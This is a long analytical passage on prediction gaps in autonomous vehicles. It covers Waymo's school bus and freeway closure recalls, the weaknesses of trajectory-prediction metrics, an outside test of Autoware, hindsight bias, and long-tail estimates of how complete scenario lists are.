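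In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, or "Reference Driver", a model that could address the question (Waymo, 2026). ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, as one of the UN's two simulated drivers does. It builds on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) and uses the same approach as the 2023 simulation of a driver passing a double-parked vehicle. Waymo does not appear to have published what speed ReD would have chosen on 24th Street.

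### School buses, where the law requires the expectation

Drivers usually have to judge for themselves how likely it is that a child is out of sight, but lawmakers have in effect decided that the chance of an unseen child near a stopped school bus always justifies stopping. In Texas, for example, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and remain stopped, whether or not a child is visible.

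In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. On September 22, one approached a stopped bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and judged that similar incidents had likely occurred, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

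Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles documented by the Austin school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin district described a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road."

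No collision occurred in any of the passes in Waymo's recall, and no public report describes a collision in any pass since then.

The cause was a wrong prediction about the bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to let the bus proceed.

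The older feature made sense for a city bus trying to leave its stop, but a school bus uses its flashing lights and stop arm to show drivers that it is not waiting to leave. Even if the bus had been about to move, the law still required the car to remain stopped. The software therefore needed a firm rule as well as a better prediction, and Waymo's remedy prevents the car from putting the bus's progress ahead of its own duty to remain stopped.

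Waymo installed the new software between November 5 and 17, 2025. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all from September 25 to November 14.

### Why the passes continued

The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was still installing the fix for part of that month, so some of those cars may not have had it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pickup and drop-off times. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would agree. Waymo refused, according to the district's account in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

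The district also lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test. An official said that "another two or three violations" followed, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature.

At least one later pass had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin on January 12, 2026, for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past.

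The software responded correctly until the remote worker's answer overrode it. A rule that remote workers cannot overrule a visible stop arm might have helped, but a better prediction of the bus's movement would not have. Remote workers can still be a useful safeguard after a crash, as they could have been in San Francisco.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

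The fix clearly did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents much less frequent. Most of them came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The first known incident came eight weeks before Waymo finished the installation, and the query opened almost a year after it was finished. At a constant rate, about 86 percent of the incidents would have come after the fix. A bare majority would be consistent with a large drop in the rate, although NHTSA's count may not cover the whole year. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

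Waymo has also argued that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. People often break the law by passing stopped school buses, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on January 12. Koopman replies that the available data suggest Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse than human drivers, but he does not show the calculation. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encounter, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency also asked for recordings that show the paths the software predicted for other road users in each incident. These would help establish which passes came from wrong predictions.

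### The five questions applied to hidden people

Drivers have long known that children run out from between stopped cars and that cyclists sometimes follow closely behind trucks. The rule about school buses was written into law. More than two years before the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's researchers had modeled a driver slowing down for a possible pedestrian behind a double-parked vehicle.

It is not known whether Waymo's software could represent someone it had not detected, but the technology to do so existed, at least in research. In the school bus incidents, the cars often stopped before they drove on, which shows that the software could produce the required behavior.

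As far as the published accounts show, nothing directly revealed the girl in Santa Monica until she emerged. But the time of day, the school, the line of stopped cars and the other children all suggested that a child might emerge, which was enough to justify slowing down. There was less warning of the cyclist in San Francisco, where the only sign was a truck that blocked the view. The school buses gave the clearest warning, with flashing lights and extended stop arms.

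If the car had expected the girl, the outcome would very probably have been different, since the car could have stopped from just under 16 mph. The cyclist's case is less certain without the speed before braking, but a car that waited for a clear view would not have been in the cyclist's way. Passing the school buses caused no collision, so expecting hidden people there would only have lowered the risk.

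Slowing down near the school was also affordable. Driving 100 meters at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about four seconds longer. If that delays three vehicles, and people's time is worth $30 an hour, the cost C is about 10 cents. Suppose slowing down prevents an average of $100,000 in harm whenever a child does run out. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance of a child running out is more than one in a million. The chance is very likely higher than that on a street full of parents dropping off their children, but it may not be next to a row of empty parked cars at three in the morning.

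A robotaxi that took the same precaution beside every parked car would be very slow. Engström and colleagues also warn that overcautious driving can surprise other road users and create new risks. The software therefore has to estimate from the surroundings how likely it is that a person is hidden, which is harder than predicting the path of someone it can see. It does not need that estimate for a stopped school bus, because the law requires the vehicle to wait.

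## Whether learned prediction and software recalls close the gaps

Engineers cannot specify by hand how likely a hidden child is on every street at every hour, so many developers train their prediction software on recorded traffic. Such training might have closed the gap in Tempe, because recordings of city streets contain many people crossing away from crosswalks. When a gap still appears, the developer changes the software and, if the fault is a safety defect, also files a recall.

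### From written goals to recorded traffic

Uber's engineers wrote the rule that a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane has the goal of continuing along it. A learned predictor has no such rule. It typically takes in the recent positions of each road user the car is tracking, along with a map of lanes and crosswalks. It outputs a handful of possible paths for each one over the next several seconds, with a probability for each path.

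Developers train a prediction model by running it on recorded scenes, comparing its predicted paths with what people did next, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. The recordings show the correct answer, so developers don't have to think of each behavior in advance or name it.

Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, so recordings from their routes would have included many midblock crossings. A predictor trained on those recordings would probably have learned that someone walking steadily across one lane usually continues into the next. But it would have had little information about how Herzberg was moving if the software had kept discarding her earlier positions.

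Cruise's predictor was already machine-learned in 2023, but the car still did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian. Collisions between two other road users are so rare that a developer could record traffic for months without capturing one. Learned prediction is therefore a good remedy for behavior that is common on the road but missing from the engineers' rules, as in Tempe, but much less effective for behavior that is also missing from the recordings.

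### How a good score can hide a bad prediction

Researchers often score predictors by average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between where the software predicted someone would be and where they went:

ADE = (1/T)·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

Here e_t is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at time step t. Suppose the software predicts that a pedestrian will continue along the sidewalk, but she steps into the road. After one, two and three seconds, she is 0.5, 1.5 and 4 meters from her predicted positions. The ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4)/3 = 2 meters.

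Another measure, the miss rate, is the share of cases in which the predicted final position is too far from the real one. A common cutoff is 2 meters, so this prediction is a miss. When the software predicts several paths, both measures usually count only the one closest to the actual path.

Averages can favor the more dangerous predictor. Suppose two predictors forecast the paths of 1,000 pedestrians, ten of whom step into the road:

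| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the 990 who stay on the sidewalk | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |
| Average error for the 10 who step into the road | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| ADE over all 1,000 | 0.307 m | 0.288 m |

Predictor B has the better score, although it does badly on the only ten people the car could hit. If its only misses are those ten predictions, its miss rate is 1 percent, which looks excellent. A predictor whose misses were all harmless could have the same rate.

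Scoring only the closest path also ignores how much probability the predictor assigned to it. If one of six predicted paths correctly has the pedestrian stepping into the road, the score can be nearly perfect even when the predictor gave that path a probability of one in 10,000. Few planners would slow down for a path that unlikely, so the car still has a behavior gap. Some benchmarks add a penalty when the closest path had a low probability.

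Training tends to neglect rare behavior for a similar reason. A common training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what the person did. If a behavior happens once in 10,000 cases and the predictor rates it at one in a million, this hundredfold error raises the average penalty by only about 0.00036. Rating a fifty-fifty choice at 45 percent raises it by about 0.005, or 14 times as much. Correcting the small error about the common choice therefore lowers the average penalty much more than correcting the large error about the rare behavior.

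This may partly explain why models trained on ordinary driving so often predicted safe endings for clips of crashes in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. Developers can give rare cases more weight in training or add simulated ones, but someone has to choose which cases to add. Unless the developers also correct for the extra weight, the predictor will predict those cases too often and the car will brake unnecessarily.

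### An outside test of Autoware

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software without using any knowledge of how it worked. Most of their results are for Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system that researchers use widely. They ran it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

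Their first test resembles a driving exam, with 14 scenarios such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The researchers varied the speeds and distances in each scenario and ran every case three times. A collision in any run meant the software failed the scenario. Autoware passed six of the 14.

The car avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but in only seven of the 33 cases away from one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the car's failure to recognize that the pedestrian intended to cross, which resembles the problem in Tempe seven years earlier. Weak braking also contributed. In one failed case, the pedestrian was 14.7 meters away at the start, and the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 meters per second squared. Even if it had braked that hard immediately, it could have stopped within 14.7 meters only from 19 mph or less. At 7 meters per second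 squared, Uber's old limit, it could have stopped from 32 mph.

The researchers deliberately included more of the difficult cases, so the 26 failures out of 33 can't be used to estimate how often Autoware would hit people on real streets. Commercial software did better. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases that the researchers tried on the real track at 20 mph, including five in which a child-sized dummy crossed away from a crosswalk. Ten cases are too few to say much about reliability, but they suggest that current software can handle such situations.

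The second test put Autoware in simulated traffic for about 3,500 laps of a route. Dangerous movements are rare in real traffic, so the researchers made them more frequent and then corrected for this by giving each crash a weight:

w = (probability of the movement in real traffic) / (probability in the test)

Suppose pedestrians step in front of a car in one of every 10,000 real encounters but in one of every 10 simulated ones. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car hits 30 of the 100 people who step out in 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is

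30 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 3 crashes per 100,000 encounters.

Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate that Autoware would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

The test also exposed an error in Autoware's predictor. The automated car had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection and blocked the traffic behind it. It was yielding to a car on the cross street that had a red light, because it predicted that this car would keep its current speed. The predictor did not consider traffic lights, a limitation already documented in Autoware's manual.

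The result was a needless stop. Assuming that a car will keep its current speed looks more like a simple rule than something learned from traffic, but a learned predictor without information about the traffic lights would have a similar problem. Suppose that 60 percent of all recorded cars at a certain distance and speed drove through the intersection. The predictor's best estimate would be 60 percent for every such car, although the true chance is close to 100 percent on green and close to zero on red. More recordings would not help until the developers added the lights to its inputs.

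Making dangerous movements more frequent helps only if the simulation can produce them. The researchers' simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to Michigan's real rate of 3.00. This suggests that the simulation is realistic for ordinary kinds of crash, but it does not show that the simulation could produce a pedestrian thrown from one lane into another.

### A recall for a whole class of situations

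A recall report has to describe a defect, and some descriptions are narrow. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which Waymo's cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. A fix for only that fault would not help with other obstacles, such as a fallen tree.

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones was much broader, so it is a better test of whether a recall can fix a whole class of situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

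Cones and signs don't move, so these were not gaps in predicting behavior, but they show how several cars can make the same mistake. The 13 entries into closures happened on only three days, probably because every car that reached the same closure was running the same software. Two Waymo cars had hit the same towed pickup in 2023, also because they were running the same software.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. All the driverless cars had the new software by June 29. The recall report describes these changes but includes no test results.

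The fix did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 entries in 38 days before the fix. The fix may still have reduced incidents per mile, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period.

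On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, which covers 4,488 vehicles and had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. Keeping the cars off freeways, as Waymo is doing for now, is the only remedy so far that is certain to cover every kind of freeway closure, but it means giving up driverless freeway rides.

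### Patrol cars holding back traffic

One of the incidents behind California's ban did involve other road users, though there was no collision. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers slow all the traffic behind them, usually by weaving across the lanes, to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to force it to slow down. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

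Waymo has apparently not published what its software predicted, but one likely mistake is that it predicted wrongly where the patrol cars would go. A car going 10 mph faster than a patrol car needs about four seconds to gain the 60 feet it takes to get past. In that time, a patrol car moving sideways at 6 feet per second crosses two lanes, so a space that is open when the Waymo starts to pass can close before it gets there. Software that simply extends the patrol car's current motion would miss this whenever the officer is about to turn back.

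The software may instead have predicted the patrol cars' paths well enough but not recognized the weaving as a signal to stay back. Passing a slow vehicle is normally reasonable if there is room, but these officers were driving slowly to keep everyone behind them. A predictor scored only on positions could do very well here without giving the planner any information that would rule out passing.

Either mistake would be a behavior gap, because the behavior model has to cover the state "holding back traffic". The gap was also avoidable, since traffic breaks are a familiar police method and staying behind one delays a driver only briefly.

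The summer recall included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The accounts of the traffic break do not mention a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied. A software fix can therefore improve the right behavior but apply it in too few situations.

Waymo's other November recall also concerned police directions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, before it filed the recall.

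An officer's signal to stop still applies when a truck passes between the officer and the car, but the software stopped using it. Similar errors contributed to the Tempe crash and to the dragging in San Francisco. In all three cases, the software discarded information it had established about a person without any evidence that it was no longer true. A recall requires only the company that files it to make a repair, so Cruise's recall did not require Waymo to check its own software for this kind of error.

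### How often prediction is named

The best published count covers disengagements rather than crashes. In the reports that Khan and colleagues sorted, the most common specific problem was a wrong estimate of another road user's behavior or path, ahead of inaccurate object detection. But companies gave distinct descriptions in only 4 percent of their reports and reused the same wording in the rest. Khan and colleagues also caution that their categories generally describe what the system failed to do, not the root cause.

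The result depends on which categories a study uses. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarize sorted 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 into perception, planning, control, hardware and software, and a group for the environment and other road users. It had no category for prediction, so it must have counted any disengagements caused by wrong predictions under the other categories.

Recall reports are more detailed. Eleven recalls by Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and Avride can be sorted by the fault that the companies described:

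| Fault described | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Wrong prediction about another road user | Cruise 2022 (left turn), Cruise 2023 (articulated bus), Waymo 2024 (towed pickup), Zoox 2025 (car at a driveway), Waymo 2025 (school buses) |
| Wrong response to a hazard or place, or failure to recognize it | Waymo 2026 (flooded lanes), Waymo 2026 (construction zones), Waymo 2026 (closed freeway lanes) |
| Unsafe lane change | Avride 2026 |
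| Wrong impact location after a collision | Cruise 2023 (dragging) |
| Failure to stay stopped for an officer | Waymo 2026 (hand signals) |

Wrong predictions account for five of the eleven recalls listed. This is not an estimate of their share of all recalls, because the list favors crashes that involved someone else's movement and omits several recalls, such as those over collisions with fixed objects. Companies have repeatedly named wrong predictions in recalls since 2022, and each of the five recalls concerned a different behavior.

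Rare behavior probably causes only a small share of all crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. Some of those crashes could still have involved a wrong expectation of another road user, since ordinary behavior, such as a bus not yielding, can also be mispredicted.

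### What would show that a fix works

Companies usually support a fix by publishing a statement that the new software would have avoided the original crash, as Uber and Cruise did. Such statements are probably true, but they are weak evidence that the software will avoid the next crash, because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

When a defect rarely causes crashes, driving without another one is also weak evidence that a fix worked. If the fix did nothing, a fleet that drove three times the average distance between such crashes would still have a 5 percent chance of having none. Cruise estimated that the defect behind the dragging would cause one serious collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without one before anyone could be reasonably confident that a fix had made any difference. At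 the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in the fall of 2025, that would take between 15 weeks and almost three years.

The failure of the construction-zone fix was discovered within months because Waymo's cars encountered closed lanes so often. An equally poor fix for a rare behavior could go unnoticed for years, so published simulations matter most for rare defects. The most useful simulations would test many variations of the crash that the engineers had not used while writing the fix, and show how often the new software brakes unnecessarily. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, with its 20 variations, came closer to this than most recall reports do.

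### Waymo's injury record

These failures come from a fleet with a very good overall safety record. According to company figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. They were also in 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

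Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers. If that is an 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about 185, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, supports the direction of this result. It compared crash rates over about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower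 in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Because the difference varies so much by city, an average over all of Waymo's cities may be a poor guide to how its cars will do in a new one.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. The school bus passes, for example, began after a single software release in August 2025.

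The record also measures the whole system. Robotaxis are never drunk or tired, and their sensors cover every direction at once. These advantages could greatly reduce injuries even if the cars were no better than people at predicting what others will do.

A rare behavior gap may barely change an overall injury rate, just as it may barely change an average displacement error. Suppose Waymo's cars had a defect that caused serious collisions at the rate Cruise estimated for its own cars. It would cause about 3 to 27 such collisions over 270 million miles, and removing it would raise the 82 percent reduction by less than three percentage points. Near misses don't affect that figure, so it doesn't reflect the attempt to pass the patrol cars or the school bus passes.

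For the people Waymo's cars share the road with, the 841 crashes matter far more than a few percentage points. But we cannot tell from that figure whether a particular gap is still open. Before letting Waymo back on its freeways, California requires the company to show specifically that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. The state has given no timeline for its decision.

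## The argument that these gaps were avoidable, and the objections

California's condition makes sense only if a company can prepare its cars for particular hazards before they cause harm. Critics of Uber, Cruise and Waymo often assume the same about the crashes and near misses described so far. Their argument has three premises:

1. In each crash, the behavior was of a kind that people already knew about.
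2. A developer can collect the known kinds before it puts its cars on the road.
3. Once it has collected a kind, the developer can model it and make the car act on it at a tolerable cost.

If all three are true, the developer could have closed each gap in advance. Closing a gap would have prevented a crash only if the car also had evidence in time and a response that would have worked, which depends on the facts of each case.

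The word "kind" has to mean the same thing in all three premises. If the kinds are very broad, the first premise is easy to defend and the third is nearly impossible to defend. If they are very narrow, the reverse is true.

### How finely to describe a behavior

Any event is foreseeable if the description is vague enough, and no event is foreseeable if the description includes every detail. The second crash in San Francisco, in which the Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom a Nissan had just hit, fits at least four descriptions:

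| Description | Known beforehand? | Cost of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Something enters the car's lane | Certainly | The car could hardly move |
| A pedestrian who has just left the lane comes back | Yes | About half a second of driving each time |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian in the next lane and throws them into the car's lane | In general terms | Very low, if the car stops only after the first impact |
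| A Nissan carries a pedestrian for 1.7 seconds and drops her 21.5 feet ahead | No | Nothing, because it will not happen again |

When Cruise's staff called the scenario "unrealistic", they had something like the last description in mind. A critic could win the argument just as easily by relying on the first.

A designer needs the broadest description that covers only situations in which the car has the same evidence and should respond in the same way. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she might have been about to turn back or to be thrown back. In both cases, the evidence was a person standing in the path of an approaching car and the sensible response was to stop accelerating, so the second description is right for that moment. After the impact, the car had different evidence and good reason to stop firmly, so the designer also needs the third description.

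Sometimes a small detail means that two similar scenes need separate categories. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop in both cases. It can leave the fixed sign once the way is clear, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the other sign to "slow". Training data will include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but may lack this combination.

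*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical way to decide whether a failure is a new kind. The paper covers AI systems in general, and its main example is software that writes code. It lets a developer count a failure as new if none of the developer's existing fixes would have dealt with it. By this test, the number of kinds depends partly on how broad the fixes are. A rule that covers only pedestrians who turn back would leave the thrown pedestrian as a new kind, while a rule against accelerating near anyone stranded in the next lane would cover both.

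The level of description is therefore not just a matter of taste, and the objection doesn't refute the first premise. But it does mean that critics can't use one description to show that a behavior was known and a narrower one to show that preparing for it was easy.

### Judging after the fact

The question of whether a behavior was known usually comes up after a crash, when people already know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment.

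Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw four possible outcomes. One group did not learn which outcome had happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

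Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four endings each. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

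The endings also changed which facts students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this as the most relevant fact, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it mattered much less.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending. The difference was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who had not been told the ending had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points.

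Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the same bias on a decision about a precaution. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a possible $1 million flood, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent, which is the C/H threshold from the fifth question about affordability. Of 25 Stanford students who judged the decision beforehand, 24 percent would have hired the operator. Another 51 heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and 56.9 percent held the city responsible. About half of the second group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

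FORRT's replication page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite other studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons, physicians and voters, so the evidence does not depend on one experiment. Their own result shows that the two groups of students disagreed, but not which group was right. They acknowledge that people may also underestimate dangers that have not yet happened.

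Hindsight bias is a serious problem for the first premise. After the Tempe crash, the changing labels look like an obvious warning, just as the officers' caution did to students who knew that the British had won. An investigator can judge how strong a warning they were only by checking how often labels change when no crash follows, and Uber has not published that figure.

One reply is that a crash can be evidence that the behavior was more common than people thought. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of how probable it was beforehand. Fischhoff accepts the point for events that recur. If the Gurkhas had won two of four similar wars and then won a fifth, someone estimating their chances could properly raise the estimate.

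Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that a behavior occurs once every billion miles and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it occurs once every 10 million. Its fleet then encounters the behavior once in its first 5 million miles. This result is about 60 times more likely at the higher rate, so the developer should now be about 87 percent sure that the higher rate is correct.

The calculation works only if the developer had singled out that behavior beforehand. If 1,000 different behaviors each occur once every billion miles, a fleet will encounter one of them about every million miles. An encounter with some very rare behavior is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence of whether that behavior was rare.

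Records from before a crash are a better safeguard against hindsight. Uber had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and Texas had written the school bus rule into law. The record is weaker for the pedestrian thrown into the next lane, because it was only after the crash that Koopman called such an event foreseeable, and it is weakest for the towed pickup.

Tests of older software can also help rule out hindsight, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit a crash that had not happened yet. The emergency braking system that avoided hitting Herzberg in most of Volvo's simulations was already on the market when she died.

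Hindsight bias can also make developers overconfident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns in its abstract that many surprises may follow a past that seems to have had none. Engineers who see each past crash as predictable may conclude that their list of behaviors is nearly complete.

### Too many kinds to list

Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that such a list may never be close to complete. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that surprises on the road may have a "heavy tail", meaning that so many rare kinds exist that together they make up a large share of the risk. If so, a company can't make its cars safe enough just by driving them and fixing failures as they occur.

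*What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a reason to expect such a tail. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a bus is present, can combine in more than a million ways. The rare problems also differ so much that fixing one does not fix the others.

Two fleets can have the same rate of surprises and very different prospects. In this example, all the kinds within a fleet are equally common:

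| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10 million miles | Once per billion miles |
| All surprises together | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Kinds seen after 30 million miles | 95 | 296 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | 5% | 97% |
| The same chance after 270 million miles | Almost zero | 76% |

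If both developers fix every kind of surprise they see, Fleet A's developer will have eliminated 95 percent of that fleet's surprises after 30 million miles. Fleet B's developer will have eliminated only 3 percent, despite making more than three times as many fixes.

A developer does not know how many kinds exist, but it can still estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The method, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 and known as the Good-Turing estimate, is

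chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events seen).

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 surprising events, and 60 kinds of event appear exactly once among them. The estimate is 60/200, or 30 percent. Even if the software now handles every recorded kind perfectly, about three in ten of the next surprises will be of a kind not yet recorded.

This works because the 201st event should be new about as often as an event removed at random from the 200 would be new to the other 199. The removed event would be new only if its kind occurred once, which is true of 60 of the 200 events, or 30 percent. How the other 140 events divide into kinds makes no difference.

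The estimate also distinguishes the two fleets. After 30 million miles, each has recorded about 300 surprises. Fleet A has recorded about 15 kinds of surprise exactly once, for an estimate of 5 percent, and Fleet B has recorded about 291, for an estimate of 97 percent.

With only 200 events, the result could easily be off by several percentage points. The method also assumes that the next events will come from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones, which may not be true in a new city. If a developer checks the estimate after every test and stops when it first looks low enough, the estimate may be low only by chance. Li and colleagues address this with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

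Collecting one example of a kind may not be enough to learn it, either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a system has seen too few times to handle reliably. In the example of 200 events, suppose that 15 kinds occurred exactly twice. The chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen at most once is then about

(60 + 2 × 15) / 200 = 45 percent.

All these figures depend on how finely the developer divides events into kinds. Merging similar kinds reduces the number that appear only once, so the list looks more complete without any new data. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, examined this trade-off between detail and completeness by using software to sort recorded highway traffic into catalogs of different sizes. They treated completeness as a coupon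 collector's problem, in which the goal is to find how many random draws it takes to get every coupon in a set. If all categories are equally common, it takes an average of about 520 draws to see all of 100 categories and about 7,500 to see all of 1,000. Real categories vary in frequency, and the rarest take much longer to appear.

Roßberg and colleagues also add a hypothetical new category and ask how much data a developer would need to find it. If it makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the developer needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

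The heavy tail is a convincing objection to the claim that a developer can list every kind of behavior. But the second premise covers only kinds that people already know, and a developer can learn about many of those without test driving. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so something that happens once every billion miles happens about 3,000 times a year. Many of these events are never recorded, and police reports often leave out details an engineer would need. Even so, crash reports, traffic laws and conversations with bus drivers and crossing guards can reveal kinds of behavior that a small fleet might not encounter for decades.

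Showing that developers could have avoided any one gap does not show that they could have avoided all of them. Uber could have prepared for midblock crossings, and Google for a bus that did not yield, even if neither could have prepared for everything. Developers with limited time should start with behavior that is common or deadly, and midblock crossing is both. A developer is harder to blame for not anticipating the towed pickup, which would have been far down any sensible list of priorities.

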